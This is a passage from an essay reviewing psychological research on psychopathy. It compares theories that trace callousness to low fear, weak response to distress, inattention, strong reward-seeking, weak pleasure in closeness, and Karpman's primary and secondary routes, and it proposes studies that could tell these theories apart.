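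The typical boys rated genuine laughter 4.15 on average, and the callous boys rated it 3.26. The callous boys also showed a weaker response in the front of the insula, which may help connect an urge to act with a feeling. This weaker response statistically accounted for about 27% of the difference in ratings. The callous boys distinguished genuine from posed laughter about as well as the typical boys, and the hearing regions of their brains responded normally. Like Martin, they could recognize what other people felt without being much affected by it.

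The study does not show that this response is specific to callousness. The other disruptive boys averaged 3.54, which did not differ significantly from either of the other groups, and the two disruptive groups did not differ significantly in the relevant brain regions when compared directly. A boy who is often in trouble may have fewer friends to laugh with. O'Nions and colleagues accept that poor relationships could have caused the weak response to laughter rather than resulted from it.

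Weak contagion also need not mean weak pleasure, since a boy might catch little of his friends' amusement and still love being with them. *Reduced contagious yawning in psychiatric disorders* reports that people with stronger psychopathic traits are generally less likely to catch a yawn, although nearly all of its studies tested people outside clinics. But people don't catch yawns because they enjoy yawning together. In The Psychologist, Viding told the psychologist Uta Frith that affiliation is "a primitive capacity to resonate with others", which could cover yawning as well as laughter. Waller and Wagner use "affiliation" to mean the pleasure of bonding.

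### Four things people want from each other

Researchers use "social reward" to mean very different things. In *Defining Social Reward*, Stijovic, Siegel and colleagues reviewed 384 studies and found no agreed definition. Human studies use smiles, attractive faces or signs of approval, while rodent studies use play, grooming and huddling.

At least four motives need to be distinguished in psychopathy: enjoying closeness, which includes affection and shared fun; wanting to be liked and accepted; wanting to be admired; and enjoying dominating others, whether or not they like you. Wanting to be admired differs from wanting to be liked and accepted because a person can seek admiration from people whose company bores him.

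In *Inverted Social Reward*, Foulkes, McCrory and colleagues (2014) asked 505 adults online how much they enjoyed six kinds of social experience, then repeated the questions with 110 men in Britain, mostly students. The table gives the correlations between this enjoyment and the affective traits of psychopathy, such as lack of empathy.

| Enjoyment of | Online sample | Men in Britain |
|---|---|---|
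| Being cruel or using others | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Being kind and fair | −0.43 | −0.26 |
| Being admired | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Socializing in groups | 0.00 | −0.05 |
| Frequent sex | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Letting others take charge | 0.08 | 0.18 |

Foulkes and colleagues call this pattern inverted, meaning that psychopathic people enjoy cruelty and dislike kindness. The correlations don't establish this, because they would look the same if callous people enjoyed kindness a little and everyone else enjoyed it a lot. The link with cruelty is also partly circular, because someone who says he enjoys embarrassing others is already describing himself as callous.

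The results suggest that callous people enjoy dominating others more than most people do. Foulkes and colleagues could not tell whether they enjoyed the victim's pain or the power that came with causing it. If Martin enjoyed only the power, he would have no reason to hurt someone who had already given in.

Callous people seem to enjoy parties and other group activities about as much as anyone, so their weak social pleasure seems limited to warm, reciprocal relationships.

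The evidence on admiration is less clear. Enjoyment of admiration was unrelated to the affective traits, but it was slightly higher in people with stronger interpersonal traits, such as manipulativeness (0.10 online and 0.21 among the men). The online result disappeared when Foulkes and colleagues controlled for age. The men also pressed a key to win points marked with either a pound sign or Facebook's thumbs-up. Those with stronger interpersonal traits were faster for the thumbs-up relative to the pound sign (r of about 0.3), but these traits were not significantly related to speed for either symbol alone. The points were also worthless, so the task is weak evidence that these men crave approval.

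Mahadevan and Jordan (2025), in *Climbing the Dark Ladder*, separated admiration from liking more directly. They surveyed 591 American adults in two studies of the Dark Triad traits: narcissism, Machiavellianism (cynical manipulation) and psychopathy. People high in these traits wanted status, defined as respect and admiration, but did not especially want inclusion, defined as being liked and accepted.

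Psychopathic people may still want to be liked as much as others do. Psychopathy correlated slightly with wanting inclusion (0.19 in the first study and 0.11 in the second) and more strongly with wanting status (0.30 and 0.29). People who want one tend to want the other, so Mahadevan and Jordan adjusted for the overlap. The link with inclusion then fell to about zero (0.02 and −0.08), while the link with status remained. They suggest that people high in these traits may want to be liked mainly because it helps them gain status, but a single survey cannot show why anyone wants to be liked.

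The second study also measured meanness, the part of psychopathy closest to callousness. After the same adjustment, meaner people wanted status slightly more than others (0.18) and inclusion about as much (−0.01). But they described their behavior as much less friendly and felt less liked. Boldness was the only part of psychopathy associated with a weaker wish to be liked (−0.24). Since bold people generally have ordinary empathy, indifference to being liked is probably not what makes a person callous.

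Of the four motives, only closeness looks weak on this evidence. But these surveys all rely on self-report, and a manipulative person may claim to want friends because it sounds better.

### Friendship and strangers

A strong wish for admiration could explain why Martin is good company in an interview, and could even make him generous when someone is watching. Foulkes and colleagues cite earlier work in which people with stronger psychopathic traits reported doing more good deeds in public but fewer anonymously. Byrnes's Approval Reward, which comes from other people's feelings about oneself, could include both being liked and being admired. The surveys give little sign that psychopathic people want either less than others do, but they might want both only for what they can get from an admirer.

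Weak pleasure in closeness easily explains why Martin has no loyalty to anyone, but it less clearly explains why he could break a debtor's arm without being troubled. Most people would not hurt a stranger on a train, even though they expect no friendship from him. Some people who prefer to live alone would still stop to help someone who had fallen in the street.

A defender could reply that closeness matters most in early childhood. On this view, a girl first learns to care about her family because she enjoys being with them, and later extends that concern to people she hardly knows. She might keep that concern even if she chose to live alone as an adult. The studies of toddlers fit this reply, but they mostly found links with callousness only a year or two later, and the study that followed children to age seven could predict very little.

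Another difficulty is that Noah gets little from his brother's company but is still bothered by his brother's crying, so he has a reason not to hit him. He might grow up distant and hard to befriend without becoming cruel. To become like Martin, he would probably also need to mind other people's distress less. Viding thinks callous children respond weakly to both happiness and distress. If so, their lack of interest in closeness may be only one result of a broader indifference to what other people feel.

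## Primary and secondary psychopathy as two routes to callousness

Most of the theories so far assume that a callous child differs from other children early on, in what he fears, notices or enjoys. But a child could also start with ordinary concern for others and lose it because of how people treat him. If callousness can develop in both ways, psychopathy has no single core deficit, and an experiment that groups both kinds of people together may miss what is wrong with either.

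### Karpman's two kinds

In 1941 the psychiatrist Benjamin Karpman divided psychopaths into two kinds. He thought primary psychopaths constitutionally lacked a conscience, whereas secondary psychopaths had one that emotional injury had disturbed. Lykken similarly separated "neurotic" inmates from the others he tested.

Kimonis (2023), in *The Emotionally Sensitive Child-Adverse Parenting Experiences-Allostatic (Over)Load (ESCAPE-AL) Model*, retells Karpman's case of Sylvia Budd. Sylvia skipped school at six, stole, set fires, and attacked other children and animals. She lied habitually and showed little remorse. Her mother had tried several times to abort the pregnancy, sent her to a day nursery when she was five weeks old, and later visited her only two or three times a week at a residential school. Karpman concluded that rejection had made Sylvia a secondary psychopath and that her crimes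 were an escape from feelings she could not bear.

Karpman classified her this way because he could point to a cause in her upbringing. He reserved "primary" for patients in whom he could find no such cause, so a patient whose family hid its cruelty would count as primary. His cases therefore can't show that mistreatment produces only one kind of psychopathy. According to Todorov, Kohls and colleagues (2024), in *Maltreatment and parenting in youth with primary and secondary callous‐unemotional traits*, he later accepted that parental rejection or neglect could contribute to primary psychopathy too.

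Researchers now usually separate primary from secondary psychopathy by anxiety, which they can measure in the present. Both kinds involve strong callous traits, but anxiety is low in the primary kind and high in the secondary kind. This distinction does not establish whether mistreatment explains the secondary kind.

### Kinds of people and clusters of traits

Some researchers also use "primary" and "secondary" for the two factors of the PCL-R. According to *Psychopathy Subgroups*, Linda Mealey argued in 1995 that strong interpersonal and affective traits mark primary psychopathy but not secondary psychopathy. The Levenson questionnaire has scales named "primary" and "secondary" psychopathy, and a 2024 study of women in South African prisons, *Morality, self-control, age, type of offence and sentence length*, still reports its results under those names.

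Karpman's terms describe two kinds of people, but the two factors are groups of traits, and everyone has a score on both. Martin could score high on both and be either calm or anxious. *A Latent Profile Analysis of Violent Offenders Based on PCL-R Factor Scores* (Lehmann, Neumann and colleagues, 2019), which Hare himself coauthored, calls it simplistic to match the two kinds to the two factors.

The researchers used a statistical method to group 215 violent offenders in Berlin by their profiles of scores. One group of 57 men had high Factor 2 scores without high Factor 1 scores, which fits Mealey's definition of secondary psychopaths. But their average PCL-R total was only 17.4, well below even the threshold of 25 suggested for German-speaking countries. They were rated from files alone, which can lower scores, but most of them were probably impulsive offenders rather than psychopaths.

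An earlier study by Andreas Mokros and colleagues supports that reading. Among 1,451 offenders who scored at least 27, they found a similar impulsive group, as well as a manipulative and an aggressive one. When they included only men who scored at least 30, the impulsive group disappeared. Lehmann and colleagues prefer to call such men sociopaths and think the label "secondary psychopath" wrongly implies that these men are psychopaths.

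Studying men of this kind can't show whether there are two routes to callousness, because many of them are not very callous. To find out, researchers have to compare anxious and calm people who are all strongly callous.

### Calm and angry prisoners

Hicks, Markon and colleagues came closer to this comparison in *Identifying Psychopathy Subtypes on the Basis of Personality Structure* (2004). They gave a personality questionnaire to 96 male prisoners whom the PCL-R classified as psychopathic, then looked for clusters in the answers. Men in one cluster, which they called emotionally stable, reacted little to stress and had a strong drive to achieve and lead. Men in the other, which they called aggressive, had strong negative emotions and little self-restraint or sense of connection to others. The stable cluster had 30 men and the aggressive one 66, according to *Personality Constellations in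 Incarcerated Men Who Scored High on Psychopathy*, a thesis from Emory University.

If these clusters match Karpman's two kinds, most of the psychopathic prisoners in this sample were not the calm, fearless people Lykken's theory describes. But the match is uncertain, because Mokros and colleagues regard both clusters as forms of primary psychopathy, one manipulative and one aggressive. Hicks and colleagues also formed the clusters from personality alone, and a man can be hot-tempered without having had a bad childhood.

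Two 2007 studies, one by Jennifer Skeem and colleagues and the other Swogger and Kosson's *Identifying Subtypes of Criminal Psychopaths*, also separated highly psychopathic prisoners into calmer and more anxious groups. Norman Poythress and colleagues later found that the more anxious group reported more childhood trauma, as Karpman would have expected. The difference in anxiety has therefore held up fairly well among prisoners, but the claim about its cause depends much more on what people say about their childhoods.

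### Maltreatment and the anxious kind

Kimonis reports that most studies from the past decade found at least two groups of callous people, one with low or average anxiety and no notable history of adversity, and another with high anxiety and a marked history of adversity. But some researchers grouped people partly or wholly by maltreatment, which makes the difference in adversity between their groups circular.

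Todorov and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing different ways of forming the groups. They studied 885 European youths aged 9 to 18 with conduct disorder, a diagnosis for persistent aggression and rule-breaking. Sorting them by callous-unemotional traits and anxiety produced a primary group of 195, a secondary group of 102, and two groups with weaker callous traits. When the researchers used maltreatment instead of anxiety, they found only a more callous and a less callous group, and could not separate mistreated callous youths from others.

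The table compares the primary and secondary groups with youths who had conduct disorder but weaker callous traits and low anxiety, and with 946 typical youths. Each of the three maltreatment scores can range from 5 to 25.

| Average score | Primary | Secondary | Conduct disorder only | Typical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety symptoms | 1.7 | 8.3 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Callousness | 13.9 | 12.7 | 10.0 | 9.2 |
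| Physical abuse | 6.6 | 7.4 | 6.4 | 5.3 |
| Emotional abuse | 8.8 | 9.6 | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Emotional neglect | 11.9 | 11.8 | 10.8 | 8.0 |

Both callous groups reported more physical and emotional abuse and neglect than typical youths, but they did not differ significantly from each other on any type. They also did not differ from the less callous youths with conduct disorder, so in this study maltreatment was related to antisocial conduct in general rather than to callousness. The anxious, secondary group scored slightly higher for abuse than the primary group. This difference might be real but too small to detect in this sample, because only 62 primary and 42 secondary youths had maltreatment data.

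An earlier meta-analysis by Todorov and colleagues gives Karpman more support. Across 29 studies of 9,894 young people, maltreatment correlated with callous-unemotional traits at 0.23, and the correlation was stronger where anxiety was high. Maltreatment may therefore matter more to the development of these traits in anxious youths, even if calm youths suffer nearly as much of it.

The primary group also had about as many anxiety symptoms as typical youths. This doesn't support the idea that primary psychopaths are unusually fearless, but it doesn't count strongly against it, because typical youths report so few anxiety symptoms that an interview about symptoms can hardly detect unusually low fear.

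Memories of childhood are weak evidence. An anxious boy may remember more cruelty than his calm brother does, and a boy who lies easily may invent some to win sympathy. Even an accurate memory of beatings would not show what they caused. Callous children tend to provoke harsher parenting, and violent parents may also pass on genes that make their children aggressive. If Martin told a prison psychologist that his father beat him, she still would not know whether his psychopathy was primary or secondary.

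### From fear to indifference

Suppose a sixth boy, Adam, minds his brother's crying even more than the girl minds hers. Their father hits both boys without warning. Crying often means another beating is coming, so the sound frightens Adam. No one comforts him afterward. He might gradually go numb to it, or he might come to expect attack from everyone and hit first, too angry to care how anyone else feels. By sixteen he could seem as callous as Tom, who never minded crying much.

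In 1996, Stephen Porter proposed a version of the numbing route in which repeated trauma could "turn off" a developing conscience by detaching emotion from thought and behavior, as in post-traumatic stress disorder. If so, callous people who are anxious should show more of this detachment, clinically called dissociation, than those who are calm. Kimonis reports that studies have mostly failed to find a consistent difference.

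Kimonis's own model starts with a child who is emotionally sensitive from birth. Harsh parenting distresses this child intensely, and the parent who should provide comfort is the source of the distress. Repeated stress damages the system that regulates the child's stress response, leaving the child callous, aggressive and impulsive. Without the inborn sensitivity, the model couldn't explain why most mistreated children don't turn out this way. Kimonis cites an estimate that 10% to 36% of children are maltreated by their parents.

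There is some evidence for this early sensitivity. In a very disadvantaged group of American children, those who had reacted strongly to frustration and novelty at six months had stronger callous traits in first grade, according to their mothers. In another study, children who fit the secondary pattern at age three had been difficult babies more often than other children, but not more often than primary children or children who had conduct problems without callous traits. A difficult temperament may therefore increase the risk of bad behavior without determining which kind.

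Tests of how callous adolescents respond to distress can help distinguish numbness from hostility. In one experiment by Kimonis and colleagues, pictures flashed on a screen, and then a dot appeared where one of them had been. People respond faster to the dot if they were already attending to that spot. Among boys in custody, the secondary group attended more readily to pictures of distress than the primary group did. In another experiment, threatening pictures made secondary boys' startle blinks unusually strong and primary boys' blinks unusually weak.

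Harma Meffert and colleagues found a similar contrast in brain scans of youths with strong callous traits. The right amygdala responded more strongly to fearful faces in those who had suffered severe maltreatment than in those who had suffered little. Kimonis cites a 2018 study by Sethi and colleagues as related evidence. However, Meffert and colleagues grouped the youths by maltreatment, and Todorov's results suggest that grouping by anxiety may not select the same people.

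These results are evidence against numbness, at least in adolescence, because a boy who had gone numb to distress should respond to it weakly. But they don't show that anxious callous boys feel sympathy. Adam may watch his mother's face for fear because she looks afraid when his father is coming. His strong response to her fear would then be concern for his own safety, and he might respond just as strongly to fear in a stranger he was happy to hurt.

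The findings on fear are also inconsistent. In *Primary and Secondary Variants of Callous-Unemotional Traits in Community Youths*, Gao and Raine (2024) describe research on the mechanisms behind the two kinds as mixed. For instance, low-anxiety psychopaths had normal fear responses in one of the conditioning studies.

### What twins can show

If primary callousness is constitutional and secondary callousness comes from injury, genes should matter less among anxious children. Researchers can test this with twins, because identical twins share all their genes while fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins are more alike in callousness than fraternal twins, genes are probably responsible. Researchers divide the remaining influences into the shared environment, which makes twins from the same family alike, and the nonshared environment, which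 makes them different and includes measurement error.

In 2014, Humayun and colleagues examined seven-year-old British twins in the top 10% for callous-unemotional traits. They estimated that genes accounted for 75% of the variation in these traits when anxiety was low and 66% when it was high. The difference was not significant, but the anxious group had only 119 children. These estimates suggest that genes, and not only environment, contribute substantially to callousness in anxious children.

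In *The nature and nurture of primary and secondary callous–unemotional traits*, Tomlinson, Pezzoli and colleagues (2026) used the whole range of scores instead of dividing the children into groups. They studied 1,196 American twins from poorer neighborhoods, then repeated the analysis with 13,486 seven-year-olds from the British project that Humayun's team had used. In both samples, nonshared environmental influences on callous traits increased with anxiety. Aggression and other disruptive behavior did not show this pattern, which suggests that the pattern was specific to callousness.

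The evidence for the genetic half of Karpman's idea was weaker. In the American sample, genetic influence did not fall significantly as anxiety rose. In the British sample it did fall, but only when the researchers assumed that the influence of the shared environment was the same at every level of anxiety. When they dropped that assumption, genetic influence rose with anxiety, and this model fitted the data best by both of their measures. Tomlinson and colleagues attribute the reversal to the difficulty of estimating how the very small influence of the shared environment changes. They may be right, but the evidence for lower heritability in anxious children is still weak.

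Neither sample included a measure of trauma. The nonshared influences could be a parent's cruelty toward one twin, but they could also be an illness, a bad classroom or a mother's less consistent ratings of an anxious child. If violence at home made both twins callous, much of its effect should appear as shared environment, which explained none of the variation in the American sample and about 7% in the British one.

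The route through injury could still be common. If some children inherit a sensitivity that makes them callous only when their parents mistreat them, and both twins grow up in the same violent home, the usual twin analysis counts the result as mostly genetic. High heritability would then be compatible with a large role for abuse, and a kinder home would still have prevented the callousness.

### Averages that hide opposites

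Averaging primary and secondary psychopaths together can hide the abnormalities of both groups. Suppose ordinary people score 10 for their response to someone's distress, primary psychopaths score 6 and secondary psychopaths score 12. A sample with the proportions that Hicks and colleagues found, 30 calm (primary) men to 66 angry (secondary) men, would average 10.1, and researchers would report a normal response. A sample with the 195 primary and 102 secondary youths in Todorov's study would average 8.1, and they would report a deficit.

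Opposite abnormalities could therefore explain some contradictory results, including brain scans that showed increased activity in some psychopathic groups and reduced activity in others. They might also help explain why Broussard and colleagues found that low fear in early childhood did not predict callousness. A sample that contains both fearless and unusually fearful callous children could show no overall link.

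But if studies mix the two kinds of psychopath in proportions that differ from prison to prison, their results should vary more than chance would explain. Kozhuharova and colleagues found almost no such variation in the link between Factor 1 and weak responses to threat (by a standard estimate, only about 4% of the differences between studies were due to something other than chance). The estimate is rough because it is based on 12 studies, but the consistency suggests that anxious psychopaths with strong threat responses are not masking a much larger deficit in that research.

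The explanation is also too convenient if researchers use it only after a disappointing result, because a supporter of any theory can claim that a failed experiment included too many of the wrong kind of psychopath. To test the claim, researchers need to measure anxiety beforehand, decide where to divide the sample, and predict a different result for each group. They have not yet agreed on a level of anxiety that separates the two kinds.

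### Absent or suppressed

Treatment could show whether an anxious, callous child has a concern for others that can be recovered. If fear and anger block Adam's concern, he should become kinder when he feels safe. Tom would need something that made other people's distress more unpleasant to him.

*Treatment Outcomes of Children with Primary Versus Secondary Callous-Unemotional Traits* (Fleming, Neo and colleagues, 2023) compared the two kinds of children after their parents received training adapted for callous children. Both groups benefited. The secondary group improved faster during treatment but lost its gains sooner afterward, as Tomlinson and colleagues report. We might expect this if calmer parenting brought out concern the children already had and the old habits at home then returned. But anxious children's behavior may simply change more easily in either direction, and better behavior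 does not necessarily mean more concern.

Lehmann and colleagues cite two studies of adult offenders in which secondary psychopaths seemed more willing to engage in treatment. Neither study found that they committed fewer crimes or fewer violent crimes afterward than primary psychopaths, and in one they committed more sexual offenses. Someone may attend therapy to relieve their own misery without feeling any concern for their victims.

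Todorov's table gives another reason for caution. Secondary youths rated themselves nearly as callous as primary ones, so if they had ordinary concern for others, their self-ratings did not show it. Concern that fear has suppressed since early childhood may also never have developed properly. A boy who spends his childhood watching for danger has few chances to learn which of his actions comfort people, even if he was born with every drive he needed to care about them.

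In Byrnes's terms, the primary route fits a reward function that gives too little weight to other people's feelings. In the secondary route, the reward function may be normal, but threat and anger keep it from governing behavior. A drive could therefore be essential to concern for others even if some callous people have it, because their fear or anger may be stronger. Byrnes makes a similar distinction between psychopathic people with low arousal and those driven mainly by anger. There is good evidence for two levels of anxiety among callous people, but the evidence that these levels correspond to the two faults is still limited.

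## Telling the accounts apart

Tom, Sam and Leo all hit their brothers and take the toy. Someone watching could not tell which boy barely minds the crying, which one doesn't notice it and which one wants the toy unusually badly. Psychologists have the same trouble with Martin. A simple formula can show where their theories predict the same behavior and where they don't. The formula is only an illustration, and none of these psychologists proposed it.

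V = gR − a(fS + sD)

V is how attractive a harmful act seems, and a person goes ahead if V is above zero. R is what he expects to gain, S is the sanction he expects, such as prison, and D is the victim's distress. The other letters are weights, which differ between people. Someone with a high g responds strongly to gains, someone with a low f hardly fears sanctions, and someone with a low s hardly minds the victim's distress. The last weight, a, is the share of the sanction and the distress that he takes in while pursuing the gain.

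### Changing one weight at a time

Suppose collecting Martin's debt by force is worth 10, the expected sanction is 5 and the debtor's distress is 11. An ordinary person, who gives each of these a weight of 1, gets 10 − (5 + 11) = −6 and leaves the debtor alone.

If distress affects him less than half as much (s = 0.4), V rises to +0.6 and he breaks the man's arm. He also breaks it if he takes in only half the consequences (a = 0.5, V = +2), or if gains attract him unusually strongly (g = 1.7, V = +1). Blair first proposed a weak response to distress, Newman proposed poor attention and Buckholtz emphasized reward, but all three faults lead to the same assault.

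If he hardly fears prison (f = 0.3), he still refrains (V = −2.5), because the man's distress alone outweighs the gain. This result depends on the numbers. If the distress were 8 instead of 11, an ordinary person would still refrain, but someone with low fear would hurt the man, because V would rise to +0.5. Even then, he would mind the man's distress, as Leo does, whereas Martin doesn't seem to mind.

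To explain callousness, Lykken therefore has to claim that children acquire concern for others through fear, so a child with weak fear grows up with weak concern. With f and s both at 0.3, V is +5.2, higher than for any of the other faults. The theory depends on this link between fear and concern, which is the part with the weakest evidence. Kochanska's fearless children could acquire a conscience through a warm relationship, and bold people generally have ordinary empathy.

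Blair's second theory can produce the same values of f and s, because its general fault in emotional learning lowers both without either weakness causing the other. Two adults with these different histories could behave identically, so researchers would have to study children to find out whether weak fear came first.

Weak pleasure in closeness has no term in the formula, because Martin had no friendship with the debtor to lose.

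### Changing the situation

Suppose Martin is on parole and wants to break his curfew for a night out. The night is also worth 10 to him, and nobody will get hurt, but the sanction is 12 because he could go back to prison. Or suppose he is about to attack the debtor when something makes him attend fully to the consequences, so that a = 1. The table gives V for each situation.

| Fault | Attacking the debtor | Breaking curfew | Attacking the debtor, with attention directed |
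|---|---|---|---|
| None | −6 | −2 | −6 |
| Weak response to distress (s = 0.4) | +0.6 | −2 | +0.6 |
| Poor attention (a = 0.5) | +2 | +4 | −6 |
| Strong reward (g = 1.7) | +1 | +5 | +1 |
| Low fear alone (f = 0.3) | −2.5 | +6.4 | −2.5 |
| Low fear, with concern learned through it (f = s = 0.3) | +5.2 | +6.4 | +5.2 |

Someone whose only deficit is a weak response to others' distress keeps his curfew like anyone else, because breaking it has no victim. People with any of the other deficits break curfew. Directing someone's attention to the consequences prevents the attack only if the deficit is inattention.

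The strong-reward account and Lykken's full theory predict the same behavior in all three situations. To distinguish them, researchers have to remove the gain and record how the person's body reacts. When there is nothing to win, Leo should still sweat before a shock and be upset by another person's crying, while someone with weak fear and weak concern should show neither reaction.

Bodily measures are necessary because choices alone can't determine every weight. Doubling g has the same effect on a person's choices as halving a. With g = 2, V is 2R − (S + D), and with a = 0.5, it is R − 0.5(S + D). The first is always twice the second, so both are above zero in the same situations. In Atanassova's study of learning, for example, participants who lacked empathy reacted little to punishment and behaved in a more reward-driven way, according to PsyPost. But anyone who gives punishment little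 weight will look driven by reward, even if he values rewards no more than other people do.

### How the predictions have fared

Psychopathic prisoners also do badly in games with no victim, so a weak response to distress can't be their only deficit. It could still be what makes them callous, while a different deficit causes their mistakes in the games.

Bertoldi and colleagues' study of twins and triplets offers some support for that division. Children with weaker skin responses were rated slightly bolder by their parents (r = −0.07) but hardly any meaner, as we would expect if weak fear and callousness were separate faults. These children also later rated themselves as slightly meaner (r = −0.08), which fits less well. Atanassova's results also count against a clean division, because the punishments in her study involved no victim.

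Directing attention has worked best when psychopathic prisoners were themselves at risk of a shock. *Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy* tested whether psychopathic people can also produce emotions more generally, and found that they could show a wide variety of emotional responses when asked to try. The researchers distinguish people who cannot feel an emotion from those who can but do not, and accept that psychopathic people do not respond appropriately in daily life.

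This result is a problem for any theory that says psychopathic people are incapable of emotion. But it doesn't show that the deficit is in attention, because a request to feel more might raise s as well as a. For example, a man who tries to feel sorry for the victim in a picture might think about an injury of his own. To test attention alone, researchers would have to direct his eyes to the victim without asking him to feel anything.

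*Brainwaves reveal two different biological roots for psychopathic behavior* (Petrova, 2026) reports a more direct comparison. Ting-Fang Soong and colleagues tested the attentional and emotional theories on the same 115 adults, none of whom had a criminal background. The participants looked at pictures, some of them distressing, such as injured people. Bursts of noise startled them 50, 700 or 4,500 milliseconds after a picture appeared, while the researchers recorded their brain waves and used a phone camera to measure how hard they blinked.

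Bolder men showed an unusually large attention-related brain wave at 700 milliseconds when they looked at negative pictures. The researchers took this to mean that the men were so absorbed in the picture that they had little attention left for the noise. Meaner people had a weaker startle blink after looking at a negative picture for 4,500 milliseconds. Disinhibition was unrelated to either response.

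If these results hold up, Newman's theory may explain boldness better than it explains callousness. His startle findings held for Factor 1 scores, but those partly reflect boldness. *Psychopathic traits moderate the interaction between cognitive and affective processing* (Dvorak-Bertsch, Curtin and colleagues, 2009) likewise found that the link between Fearless Dominance and startle in students depended on where the task directed their attention. A weak emotional response would explain meanness better.

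But Soong's team examined three traits with several measures at three different times, so a pattern could have appeared by chance in one of many comparisons. The link between meanness and startle is also hard to reconcile with earlier work by Patrick and colleagues, who linked weak startle responses to boldness. And a person may blink less hard at a picture of an injury because blood doesn't disgust him, even if he feels sorry for the victim.

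Psychopathic people may instead have negative feelings but tune them out, much as Lykken thought they could blunt a predictable shock. PsyPost's *When made to feel sad, men with psychopathic traits shift their visual focus to anger* describes a test of this idea against emotional numbness by Nastassia Riser and colleagues. Making the men sad should not have changed what they looked at if they were numb, but should have made them look away from sadness if they were tuning it out. According to the headline, they shifted their attention toward anger, which would not be expected if they were completely numb. But sadness about one's own life is different from sadness about someone else's, so even a strong response would not show that these men have ordinary sympathy.

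### Why correlations have not settled the matter

Smith and Lilienfeld's correlation of about 0.2 for response modulation has the same magnitude as the one for weak responses to threat, but the two faults could still differ in importance. Random measurement error shrinks correlations, and it shrinks them more when the measures are less reliable.

Reliability runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means no random error. The expected observed correlation is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. An observed correlation of about 0.20 could therefore reflect a true correlation of 0.40 if the reliabilities were 0.62 and 0.40, or a true correlation of 0.25 if both were 0.80. Bertoldi's parental ratings of boldness at age 9 or 10 had a reliability of 0.62, so errors of this size are realistic.

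Researchers also rarely measure one weight by itself. Skin conductance before a shock depends on both a and f, so a man whose palms stay dry might be fearless or thinking about something else. He might even enjoy the suspense, as *Psychopathic personality traits are associated with experimentally induced approach and appraisal* suggests some people do.

Different measures can give opposite results for the same men. Veit and colleagues found that the violent offenders with the weakest skin conductance responses to a face that predicted a shock still rated it as more unpleasant than a safe face. One explanation they offer is that some of these men were imitating a normal reaction. With only the ratings, the researchers would have concluded that the men had learned to dislike the face, and with only skin conductance, that they hadn't learned to fear it.

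Samples that mix anxious and calm psychopaths also make the accounts harder to tell apart. Among the psychopaths in *Psychopaths Show Enhanced Amygdala Activation during Fear Conditioning*, only the anxious ones had weak skin responses, and their pattern resembled that of calm people without psychopathy. A weak response in this experiment therefore did not identify who was psychopathic.

Researchers also tend to test each theory with different experiments. When Blair compared four theories in 2005, including one based on frontal lobe dysfunction, he had to rely largely on evidence from different people doing different tasks. Smith and Lilienfeld recommend using several measures of response modulation and estimating the underlying ability from what those measures have in common. If researchers did this for all four weights in the same people, they could see whether a weak response to distress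 still predicted callousness after controlling for fear, attention and reward.

In *A four-factor model of psychopathy assessed via neural reinforcement sensitivity theory*, Dickison, Neo and colleagues (2026) measure the approach, inhibition and avoidance systems with questionnaires and brain recordings, and compare them with four kinds of psychopathic trait. But these systems concern a person's own goals and threats. To compare all the theories, the researchers would also need to measure how strongly each person responds to someone else's distress.

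Even excellent measures would not establish cause if researchers took them all at once. For example, a low s could eventually produce a low a. *Psychopathic Traits in Youth and Associations with Temperamental Features* claims partial support for both low fear and response modulation. Both could be true of the same children, but a correlation with temperament cannot show which difference came first or whether either one made the children callous. Bertoldi's study followed children over time, but it tested their responses to a loud noise, not the rival explanations.

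### Following children and changing one thing

The long study of toddlers that would test Lykken's theory could also test its rivals if researchers measured all four weights before callous traits were well established and repeated the measurements until the children were about ten. They could record each child's bodily response to a mild threat and to another child's crying, how readily the child looked up from a toy when someone cried, and how hard the child worked for a reward. They would use at least two measures of each weight. Later, observers who did not know the early results would record whether the child comforted someone who was hurt, both when the child had nothing to lose and when helping meant giving up a prize.

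The theories predict different results. If Lykken is right, less fearful toddlers should develop less concern than others who initially respond just as strongly to crying. If Blair's first theory is right, the early response to crying should predict later concern in fearful and fearless children alike. Newman's theory implies that children who seldom look up from the toy will gradually develop less concern than others, even if crying upsets them whenever they notice it. If the main fault is an overly strong response to reward, a child's concern should develop normally and disappear mainly when there is a prize.

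The study would need about 780 children to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.10, and more to separate predictors that overlap. Bertoldi's sample was large enough to detect such a correlation, so the size is achievable, although measuring everything repeatedly would be expensive. Following children also cannot rule out a shared genetic cause, because the same genes might make a toddler slow to notice crying and, independently, make the older child callous.

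For that reason, some of the children should take part in an experiment. In a 2015 study listed on the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Fearlessness in Psychopathy* page, Baskin-Sommers, Curtin and Newman used cognitive training to try to change the problems of psychopathic offenders and a more generally impulsive group. Young children would provide a fairer test of Newman's theory, because an adult who has missed other people's distress for thirty years may no longer be able to learn from it.

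Researchers could randomly assign preschoolers with early signs of callousness either to practice noticing other people's faces and voices during play or to spend the same time playing with an equally friendly adult. A year later, the researchers would test the children without telling them where to look. If the trained children noticed distress more often and had also begun to mind it, inattention would be a strong candidate for the cause. If they noticed it more often but did not mind it, training would have raised a without changing s.

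## Low arousal as a common cause of weak sympathy and weak approval-seeking

Martin is untroubled by what he did to his debtor and by what an interviewer might think of him for it. Most theories of psychopathy concentrate on the first kind of indifference. Byrnes thinks a single brain circuit makes people care both about how others feel and about what others think of them. He proposes that physiological arousal controls how strongly this circuit responds, so a person with low arousal would have little of either motive, even with the rest of the circuit intact.

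### How the brain could register someone else's feelings

Byrnes described the circuit in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), where he was trying to explain how innate drives can respond to learned concepts. The sentence "your brother is crying upstairs" can alone upset a girl who loves her brother, but the hypothalamus and brainstem, where Byrnes places innate drives, cannot interpret it. The cortex can, but its concepts are learned from experience, so genes cannot specify in advance which of its cells will represent a brother or his tears.

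In his solution, the brainstem recognizes simple signs of another person, such as a face, a voice or a way of walking, and switches on a signal that the girl is thinking of a person. Through learning, the thought of her brother comes to switch it on too. For a fraction of a second, the signal turns her attention away from her own bodily feelings, so any feeling her mind represents at that moment is probably one she associates with him. Part of her brain has learned to recognize distress from her own experience of it, and now it responds to his distress too.

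What happens next depends on two other quantities. One is a setting that runs from friend to enemy. On the friend side, her brother's distress feels bad to her and his pleasure feels good, while on the enemy side these feelings are reversed.

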